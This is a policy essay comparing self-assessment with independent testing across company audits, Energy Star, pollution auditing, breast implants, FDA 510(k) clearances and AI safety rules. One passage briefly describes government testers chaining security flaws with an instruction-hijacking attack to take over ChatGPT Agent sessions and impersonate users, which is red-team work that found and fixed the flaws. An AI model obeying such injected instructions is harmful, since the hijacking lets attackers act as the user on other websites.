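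Notified bodies are also scarce, and the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that member states were late in setting up their conformity assessment frameworks. If 2,000 providers needed an assessment and ten bodies could each complete 40 a year, the last provider would wait five years. Medical device makers have faced a similar queue, and in 2023 the EU gave them several more years to move to its new device rules, partly because notified bodies could not certify existing products in time.

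The remaining argument is that a firm can be penalised for signing a false declaration. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaks its obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large firm and the lower for an SME. A firm with 40 employees and a turnover of €5 million therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000. If a proper bias test costs €40,000 and there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover the firm skipped it, the expected fine is at most €15,000, so skipping the test is cheaper. An order to withdraw the product could cost a one-product firm far more, but only if somebody discovers that the test is missing.

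Lawsuits add little pressure in this case. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant the software unfairly rejects has suffered none of these and must rely on discrimination law, usually without knowing how the software scored anyone else.

### Company accounts as a natural experiment

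The best evidence on what happens without an outside check comes from companies on US stock markets. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having two people approve each large payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test those controls and give a separate opinion on them, called an attestation.

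Companies with a public float below $75 million never had to obtain the attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for them, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. The exemption removes the independent check on these companies' controls, but an independent auditor still examines the accounts that the controls are supposed to protect.

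Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the benefits and costs of this exchange in dollars for 2007 to 2014. According to Free Writings, a law blog that summarised their work, they compared audit fee growth at 5,302 exempt firms with growth at firms that needed the attestation. They estimated that the exempt firms saved $388 million in total.

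They then estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt firms that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and that an auditor's attestation would have reduced the figure to 5.8%. Both figures are residual probabilities, so if the share of firms with weak controls stayed the same, the attestation's miss rate would be about three-fifths of the self-assessment's. An attestation is therefore clearly better than self-assessment, but about one in 17 reports of effective controls would still be wrong.

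To find the cost of the wrong reports, the researchers tracked the later earnings and share returns of the suspected misreporters. They attributed $719 million of lower operating performance to firms that did not repair their controls, which is nearly twice the savings. They also estimated that the failure to disclose the problem delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Adding the two figures would be a mistake, because the fall would have happened anyway and the delay mainly moved losses from people who sold in the meantime to people who bought.

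Ge and colleagues also point out that every exempt firm's shareholders benefit from lower audit fees, while the losses fall on shareholders of the few firms that misreport. A typical exempt firm can therefore truthfully say that the exemption saved it money and did no harm.

The weak point is that the firms were only suspected of having hidden control problems. Nobody had a list of such firms, so the researchers had to infer which ones they were. If they picked firms that were heading for trouble for other reasons, some of the $719 million is unrelated to the missing attestation.

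### Studies that find no loss

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) studied a later exemption and reached a more reassuring result. In a rule that took effect in April 2020, the SEC (2020) freed most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the attestation, even if their float was well above $75 million. The paper, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, last revised in November 2024, used a difference-in-differences design. The researchers measured how reporting changed after the rule at companies below the revenue limit, and subtracted the change at companies just above it. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups, such as the pandemic, provided that reporting in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

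They found no evidence that the exempted companies reported more material weaknesses, which are control faults serious enough that a major error could go undetected. Misstatements did not increase either, nor did abnormal accruals, which are unusual gaps between reported profit and cash that can indicate manipulated figures.

The same four researchers had earlier compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold from 2004 to 2015, in a study they described on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They included only companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million, on the assumption that firms close to the threshold are otherwise alike. Companies with an attestation paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% higher overheads, but their accounts were no more reliable. Some firms deliberately stay under the threshold, which weakens the assumption because they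 may differ from firms just above it in ways that also affect their accounts.

One detail in the earlier study suggests that outside examiners can become less thorough in an attestation when they expect no scrutiny themselves. The extra cost shrank in 2009 and 2010, when regulators worried that companies and auditors had become less attentive to controls. It returned to its old level from 2011, after the auditors' regulator began looking more closely at how they tested controls.

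### Counting corrected accounts

A simpler way to compare companies is to count restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counted them for 2005 to 2011. According to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), exempt companies made up 60% of all companies and almost 64% of those that restated. Their restatement rate was therefore roughly a fifth higher than that of non-exempt companies. Exempt companies tend to be smaller and may have weaker accounting departments, so the missing attestation is only one possible cause.

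GAO also compared exempt companies with one another, because a few of them bought an attestation voluntarily.

| Year | Share restating, no attestation | Share restating, voluntary attestation | Companies with a voluntary attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 80 |
| 2006 | 13.0% | 11.7% | 103 |
| 2007 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 160 |
| 2008 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 256 |
| 2009 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 435 |
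| 2010 | 7.8% | 4.6% | 350 |
| 2011 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 299 |

The yearly restatement rates average 8.9% without an attestation and 7.5% with one. The rate was lower with an attestation in six of the seven years, but the volunteers had only 7 to 24 restatements a year, so the yearly differences are noisy. The volunteers were also self-selected. A company that is proud of its controls has more reason to pay someone to confirm them, and it would probably have restated less often anyway.

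SEC officials told GAO of another problem with using restatements as a measure. A company restates only after somebody finds an error, and the chance of finding one may differ between exempt and other companies. An attestation could prevent some errors, which would lower the number of restatements, and reveal others that would have stayed hidden, which would raise it. The two groups could therefore have equal restatement rates even if one group's accounts were less accurate.

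### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Ge and colleagues asked whether a company's statement about its controls was true, while McCallen and colleagues mainly asked whether its accounts became less accurate. A company with poor controls can still publish correct accounts if its auditor catches the errors or if no errors occur that year.

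McCallen and colleagues included a measure of the controls, the number of reported material weaknesses. After the exemption, however, managers mainly decide whether to report one. If they overlook a weakness or choose not to disclose it, the number does not rise. This measure can show that companies did not become more forthcoming about bad controls, but it can't detect the silent misreporting that Ge and colleagues tried to estimate.

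The companies also differed. Many of the firms under the $75 million float limit had never had an attestation, whereas those that gained the 2020 exemption had generally been through at least one, so an auditor had already helped them find and repair their worst weaknesses. Good procedures last for a while after the auditor stops testing them, so the 2020 exemption may look less harmful in its first few years than it will later, when staff have left and systems have changed.

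Finally, the sample may have been too small to reveal a decline. Suppose 6.4% of companies restate in a year with the attestation and 8% without it, which is close to the gap in GAO's figures. A researcher would need about 4,100 company-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, but only a few hundred companies are likely to be close to any revenue limit. Measures such as accruals need smaller samples, since every company has a value to measure, but they are less direct signs of error.

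The studies suggest that self-assessments of controls are wrong more often than audited ones, but that the extra mistakes do limited damage to the average company's accounts. That second finding depends on the accounts still being audited, which is the most important independent check in the American system. The CV-screening firm has no equivalent, because nobody outside it has to test the scores that the software gives to applicants. This weakens the case of a regulator who cites the American results in favour of self-assessment for AI.

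### The proposal to exempt most listed companies

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), published in May, proposes to extend the exemption to most of the market. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting would still need an attestation. All others would become "non-accelerated filers", a category that now contains mostly companies with a public float below $75 million. The SEC estimates that this category would grow from 51.9% of companies to 80.7%, according to a law firm's summary, Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026).

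Some of the companies that would join the lighter track are already exempt from the attestation because they are newly listed. The share that would newly become exempt is therefore a little smaller, at 26.7% of all companies. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka calculate in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that this is about 60% of the companies that need an attestation today.

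Many authorities that offer a lighter track say it gives equal assurance, but the SEC accepts that the change would "likely result in a loss of the benefits of auditor attestation", including more reliable accounts. It argues that lower costs justify the loss, especially if they persuade more companies to list their shares. GAO found in 2025 that complying costs smaller companies proportionally more.

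The SEC also lists the checks that would remain. Managers must still assess the company's controls, and the auditor must still understand them well enough to plan the audit of the accounts. If the auditor finds a serious weakness during this work, it must tell the managers and the board's audit committee in writing. It would not have to look for one, and investors would see the letter only if the company chose to publish it.

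According to the SEC, companies that would still need an attestation hold about 93.5% of the market's public float. That limits the total harm the exemption could do, but not the risk to someone who invests in an exempt company. The five-year rule is also hard to justify by small companies' costs. By the SEC's count, 1,234 companies would need an attestation without that rule and 1,146 with it. The other 88 would be exempt because they are new, although each has a float of $2 billion or more.

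A company could buy an attestation voluntarily, and the SEC suggests that some would do so to please investors. But in 2011 only 5.5% of exempt companies had one, and McCallen and colleagues found that companies rarely kept theirs after the 2020 exemption. They take this as a sign that companies do not think the attestation is worth its price. But the managers who make that decision include those whose reports an auditor would contradict, and the shareholders who would lose money don't yet know that they would.

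The SEC's staff last examined a wider exemption in 2011, for companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million. Claims Journal reported that they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the lost protection for investors. The evidence has not obviously changed in the exemption's favour since then, and the new proposal would exempt companies eight times as large.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan as it stands. He argues that Congress created the relief for newly listed companies as a temporary step towards full requirements, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies. The comment period ended in July 2026, and the rule was still a proposal at the end of October.

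Investors can now see which companies have an attestation. GAO recommended in 2013 that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose this, and the SEC replied that investors could work it out from the available information. Its 2020 rule added a check box for this to the cover of the annual report. A similar box on the AI Act's declaration could show whether anyone outside the firm had tested the system.

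### Invented products with real labels

In 2010, GAO investigators tested Energy Star, a US government label for products that use little energy. At that time, the programme relied on figures that manufacturers reported themselves for most products. The investigators set up four fictitious companies and submitted 20 invented products. The agencies in charge certified 15 of them, rejected two and gave no answer on three. The certified products included an alarm clock with a petrol engine and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper stuck to it.

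A process that accepts 15 of the 17 fakes it decides on has a miss rate of 88%. But when the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency had 60 real products with the label tested in 2009, 59 met the standard. The two results are consistent if few real manufacturers made false claims, perhaps because they feared that competitors would test their products. The residual probability of an unsafe case was low because such cases were rare before assessment, and the assessment itself contributed almost nothing.

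Such a low rate can change quickly. Once the press had reported that a petrol-powered alarm clock could earn the label, any dishonest manufacturer knew how easy the label was to get. From 2011, Energy Star required a recognised laboratory to test each type of product and a separate certification body to review the results. The certification bodies also buy and retest a sample of products every year. The laboratory may belong to the manufacturer if a certification body supervises it, so the programme gained a good deal of independence without moving all testing out of manufacturers' laboratories.

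### Who pays the examiner

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law made certain factories pay a private auditor of their choice to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

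To check how accurate the ordinary reports were, the researchers sent other engineers to repeat the measurements. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to about 56%. The auditors' reports legally counted as third-party assessments, but they provided almost no assurance.

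The trial covered 473 plants. In about half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had engineers repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

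Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules also reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one achieved. Random assignment may be useless without repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements may account for nearly all of the effect. Gujarat's regulator could also impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant, and honest reports might matter less where the authorities ignore them.

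The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but an ordinary provider can choose any notified body and pays for the assessment. This resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. A notified body has more to lose than a small pollution auditor, because the state that authorised it can withdraw the authorisation. How strong that deterrent is depends on whether anyone repeats the body's tests.

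### Certified implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Its implants had a CE mark and approval from TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

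TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. During those years TÜV Rheinland did not test any implants or inspect the company's purchase records, which would have shown how little medical gel it bought. The auditors need not have been corrupt to miss the industrial silicone, because they checked the quality system and the documents, which described a good product that the company was not making.

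The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the medical device law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later still found the notified body TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU had meanwhile tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

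Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows additional tests during them, but does not mention unannounced visits. An AI provider could repeat PIP's deception more cheaply, by submitting one version of a model and selling another. A notified body can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and comparing it with a copy that an ordinary customer receives. Where customers reach the model only through the provider's servers, it would have to buy access under another name and check that the answers match. (Levels of auditor access are a subject in themselves.)

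### AI developers' results and outsiders' results

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had ranked second on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The voters were independent both times, so the difference came from Meta's freedom to choose which version they judged.

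A developer's own score can also come from unusually favourable conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. The funding did not stop Epoch from publishing this lower score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the same as the one announced. The two scores could both be accurate, but a customer who wanted to know what the product could do needed Epoch's.

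Those cases concern ability, where a developer wants a high score. On safety, developers want to find few problems, and outsiders have found some that they missed. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the model's instructions. The attack worked about half the time, letting them take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one working day, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding them.

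Competitors can also act as outside assessors. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. A rival has a motive to find fault, so the favourable result for o3 is more convincing than the unfavourable ones. The companies had switched off some external safeguards for the tests, so the unfavourable results may overstate the risk to ordinary users.

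People noticed these individual cases because something interesting happened, so they can't provide an error rate like the 9.3% for company controls. To estimate one for AI, an authority could draw a random sample of self-assessed systems, obtain the versions on sale and first repeat each provider's tests under the same conditions. Results that differed by more than chance would explain would suggest false or careless reporting. The authority could then run harder tests to find out how many providers had reported honestly on a test that was too easy.

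## Relying on similarity to a system already assessed

A firm can also save money by not repeating tests that a similar product has already passed. Suppose the 40-person firm tested its CV-screening software on 3,000 pairs of CVs last year and has now rebuilt the part that calculates the scores. It could run all the pairs again, or it could argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for last year's results to still apply. Making the argument costs almost nothing, and it is often correct. Most medical devices that need a review before sale in the United States reach the market through this kind of argument, and the EU accepts a version of it for advanced AI models.

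### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the older product, called the reference, was safe. The two products must also be alike in whatever could cause harm, and those features may not be the easiest to compare. The CV firm might show that both versions have the same purpose and overall accuracy, even though the new one was trained on different data and marks down older applicants. If the reference itself reached the market because it resembled something older, the small differences between successive products must not add up to a large one.

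Similarity to an assessed system is a reason to think a product is probably safe before anyone tests it, so it lowers the starting estimate *b* in Bayes' rule. Suppose 1.2% of fully assessed systems and 20% of unassessed systems are unsafe. A new system that shares everything important with an assessed one also has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. If there is a 5% chance that the comparison missed an important difference, in which case the new system is no safer than an unassessed one, its overall chance of being unsafe is 2.1%. If the firm repeats the argument for seven generations, each time using the previous product as the reference, the figure reaches 6.9%. In practice it would rise more slowly, because customers discover some faults between generations.

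### Two routes to the US market for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A high-risk device, such as an implantable pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval. Its manufacturer must show directly, usually with a clinical trial, that there is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A moderate-risk device, such as a powered wheelchair, usually goes through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but its technology can differ if the differences do not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

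The second route is much faster and requires less evidence. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, reported that only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data. In the 2006 fiscal year, the FDA took an average of 54 days to review one, compared with 283 days for a premarket approval application. The four researchers worked for the consumer group Public Citizen and wanted stricter rules for both routes. They noted that premarket approval usually rests on a single study, while a new drug typically needs at least two.

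Congress created both routes in 1976. It let existing devices stay on sale, and these became the first predicates.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that, with some exceptions, the process was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that it could not be made to do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The report recommended replacing the process once there was enough information to design a better one.

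Its reasoning starts from the first assumption. Equivalence shows only that a device is as safe as its predicate, and nobody had systematically assessed the devices that were on the market before 1976. The committee also found that the FDA rarely refused a device because its technology differed from its predicate's. Of the submissions with new technological characteristics that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005–2007, the FDA found 99.5% substantially equivalent.

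The committee's complaint, however, was that the available information could not support firm conclusions about whether the devices were dangerous. It saw no public health crisis and accepted that long use of the older devices gave at least some confidence in them.

The FDA (2011) replied on 29 July that the process "should not be eliminated", although the agency was open to improving it. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that US devices had a strong track record. That may be true, but it does not answer the committee, because most devices could be good even if clearance provides little evidence that they are, as with products carrying the early Energy Star label. The 510(k) process remains the usual route.

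### From a drug test to a cancer test

Hines and colleagues describe a chain of three products in which the differences accumulated, a problem known as "predicate creep".

1. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tests for illicit drugs.
2. In 2005 it cleared BioPlex 2200 software as equivalent to the drug test. The software helps doctors diagnose autoimmune disorders by comparing a patient's blood results with a database of other patients.
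3. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to the BioPlex software. This test compares gene activity in a tumour of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumours.

All three use a computer program to match a sample against stored patterns, so each step is defensible on its own. But if the cancer test's library of tumours is poor, a doctor who relies on the test could choose the wrong treatment, and good results from a drug test don't show whether that library is good. The cancer test may still be good, since a manufacturer can also supply its own data, but the chain of comparisons adds very little to that data.

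A device can also go wrong by combining features that are each familiar. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe the ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal parts that rub against each other. It combined three characteristics from different predicates. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination, and the manufacturer had to recall the hip because it shed particles. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices in 15 product categories. One of them was a gauze tool for separating tissue. The spread of categories is a useful warning that a device has moved far from its origins, but it does not measure whether patients are worse off.

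### Why recall rates point in opposite directions

Researchers have used recalls to compare the two routes. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, summarises a study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the device could cause serious harm or death. In 80 of them (71%), the device had gone through the 510(k) process. This is weaker evidence against the process than it seems, because it doesn't account for the share of all devices that take this route.

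Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, studied all the devices that reached the market, not only the recalled ones. They followed 28,556 devices from 2008–2017 until the end of 2019 and adjusted for how long each had been on sale.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share recalled | 10.7% | 27.1% |
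| Share with a recall in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

At any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall of the most serious kind. If the approval route caused these differences, it would mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous.

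The more likely explanation is that premarket approval, the stricter route, gets the riskiest devices. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new pacemakers have a serious fault and premarket approval misses a quarter of them. Then 50 faulty pacemakers go on sale with 800 sound ones, and if every fault eventually leads to a recall, the recall rate is 5.9%. Now suppose 30 of 1,000 wheelchairs are faulty and the 510(k) process misses 60% of those. The recall rate for wheelchairs is then 1.8%. Premarket approval has about three times the recall rate even though it catches 75% of faulty devices and the 510(k) process catches 40%. If the pacemakers had gone through the 510(k) process with the same 60% miss rate, 13% of those on sale would have been faulty.

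Recalls, like corrections to company accounts, depend partly on how closely someone checks for problems. Dubin and colleagues point out that devices with premarket approval are more often subject to further studies after they go on sale.

So neither the 71% nor the 2.7 measures how much assurance a manufacturer's similarity argument gives. A fair comparison would put the same kind of device through both routes, as happened with a surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to support organs that have dropped out of place. The FDA first gave the mesh 510(k) clearance based on its similarity to earlier devices. After many reports of injuries, the agency moved it to the high-risk class and demanded direct evidence. In April 2019 it found that the remaining manufacturers had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and ordered them to stop selling the mesh. The FDA had picked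 this mesh because of its bad record, though, so most 510(k) devices would probably do better.

Premarket approval has limits too. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that went through it between 2014 and 2023. Most characteristics of the devices and their studies were not significantly associated with later recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. With so few devices, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

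### Devices descended from recalled ones

A better test of the similarity argument compares 510(k) devices with one another. If safety carries over from a predicate, faults should too. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, examined devices that had a recall in the most serious category between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices had at least one predicate with a serious recall. Devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as devices based on matched predicates to have a serious recall later.

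This doesn't prove that the new devices inherited the same faults. Some kinds of device are harder to make safely, some manufacturers are less careful, and matching may not have completely removed these differences. A regulator can still use the association to decide how much evidence to ask for, because a new device with a recalled predicate belongs to a riskier group whatever the cause.

The faults can also spread before anyone notices them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestors of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. It identifies 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes sold before 1976. The typical new mesh had 33 ancestors across about seven generations. Manufacturers recalled three of the ancestors over flaws in design or materials after three to five years on the market, long enough for other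 firms to use them as predicates. Twelve of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry descended from at least one of the three.

A mesh descended from a recalled one may not have the same flaw, because the manufacturer may have changed the part that failed. Outsiders can seldom check whether the flaw remains. Eleven meshes in the network had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the FDA's public records for any of them.

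When a predicate turns out to be unsafe, the FDA does not automatically reopen the clearance of every device based on it. In draft guidance published in September 2023, the agency advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. The advice is not binding, but it addresses the problem that Kadakia's team measured.

### AI-enabled medical devices

By August 2026, when *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* was published, the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology. Nearly all AI-enabled devices go through the 510(k) process. Similarity is harder to judge for these devices than for a wheelchair. Two programs that look for fractures in X-rays can have the same intended use and the same kind of neural network, but if one was trained only on adults' X-rays, it may miss fractures in children. Reviewers comparing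 purpose and technology can easily overlook this difference in training data.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, most commonly for a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general, but fewer than 4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

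The team also checked whether each device's public FDA summary reported any clinical validation, either on stored patient data or in a new trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early AI failures, and propose either trials before sale or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer confirms the results.

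A newer study makes the link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found these recall rates:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

The raw recall rate is three times as high for products without a clinical study as for those with one. But manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. If the combined products were also less likely to have a study, hardware would explain part of the gap. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined product's chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one.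 For devices with no information, the estimated hazard was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

There were only 43 recalled devices, and "reported a study" is an easy standard to meet. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which used the same 903 devices, found that 13 of the 43 had a clinical study, and that details of the study's design were available for only four of those 13. A weak study may provide little more assurance than none. Neither group of researchers could compare the two routes, because so few AI devices have gone through premarket approval. Their results suggest that direct evidence about a device probably adds something to a similarity argument, but they don't show how much.

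AI products also change after clearance. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes, including how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new submission. Only the version from before those changes may serve as a predicate for another device. This prevents one kind of creep, because a competitor can't claim equivalence to a version that the FDA never reviewed.

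### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a similar shortcut. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk, normally requires a developer that signs the code to have independent outsiders evaluate a model. The developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer judges this separately for each risk, so a model might be exempt from outside evaluation for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

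The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the Commission's AI Office has received the report on it. Alternatively, it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
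- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
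- There are no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reason to think that it is.

These conditions are stricter than substantial equivalence in some ways. A developer must compare the things that could cause harm, such as the ability to help with a weapon, and allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know. Chains in which each model relies on an earlier one also seem harder to build. The FDA accepts any legally marketed 510(k) device as a predicate, but a reference model under the code must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped the outside evaluation arguably hasn't, though a developer could reply that the model completed everything the code required of it, and the text doesn't explicitly rule this out.

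The exception for older models repeats Congress's 1976 decision. OpenAI's o3, for example, can be a reference although nobody assessed it under the code. The damage is limited because a new model is not allowed to be noticeably more capable than its reference. The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of anything on sale in July 2025, so the exception mostly helps developers of smaller and cheaper models. Congress set no comparable limit, so a surgical mesh from before 1976 could support new products for forty years.

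### What the developer may leave out

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Required unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
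| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model and report to the AI Office. The assessment therefore covers almost the same ground, and it is lighter because it leaves out the outside evaluators. The developer also decides for itself whether the model is similar to one already assessed. It must justify that conclusion in its report to the AI Office, but the office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale. A false claim of similarity could therefore remove the evaluators who were most likely to discover that it was false.

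If a reference later proves unsafe, the code gives the developer six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. That is better than taking no action on the descendants, as happened with the recalled meshes, but six months is a long time if the problem is serious. The developer would still have other duties during that time, and evidence against the reference may also be a reason to reassess the new model at once.

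### Developers' own exemptions

AI developers have written similar exemptions into their safety policies. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If not, it needed no further testing. A model counted as notably more capable if its results in risky fields corresponded to at least four times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. It also counted if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure what those improvements added.

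The choice of reference matters more in this rule than the factor of four. Suppose each new model has 30% more effective compute than the one before. Anthropic compared new models with the last fully assessed one, so the sixth model after it would have 4.8 times its effective compute and need the comprehensive assessment, if the passing of six months had not already required one. No model would ever have reached the threshold if each had been compared only with its predecessor. The FDA could similarly limit predicate creep by requiring a comparison with the last device in the chain that had direct evidence of safety.

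OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards did not address. It covered small updates and distilled models only if their capabilities had increased by an unexpectedly large amount. Finding such an increase requires testing, so the exemption depended on the quality of those first tests.

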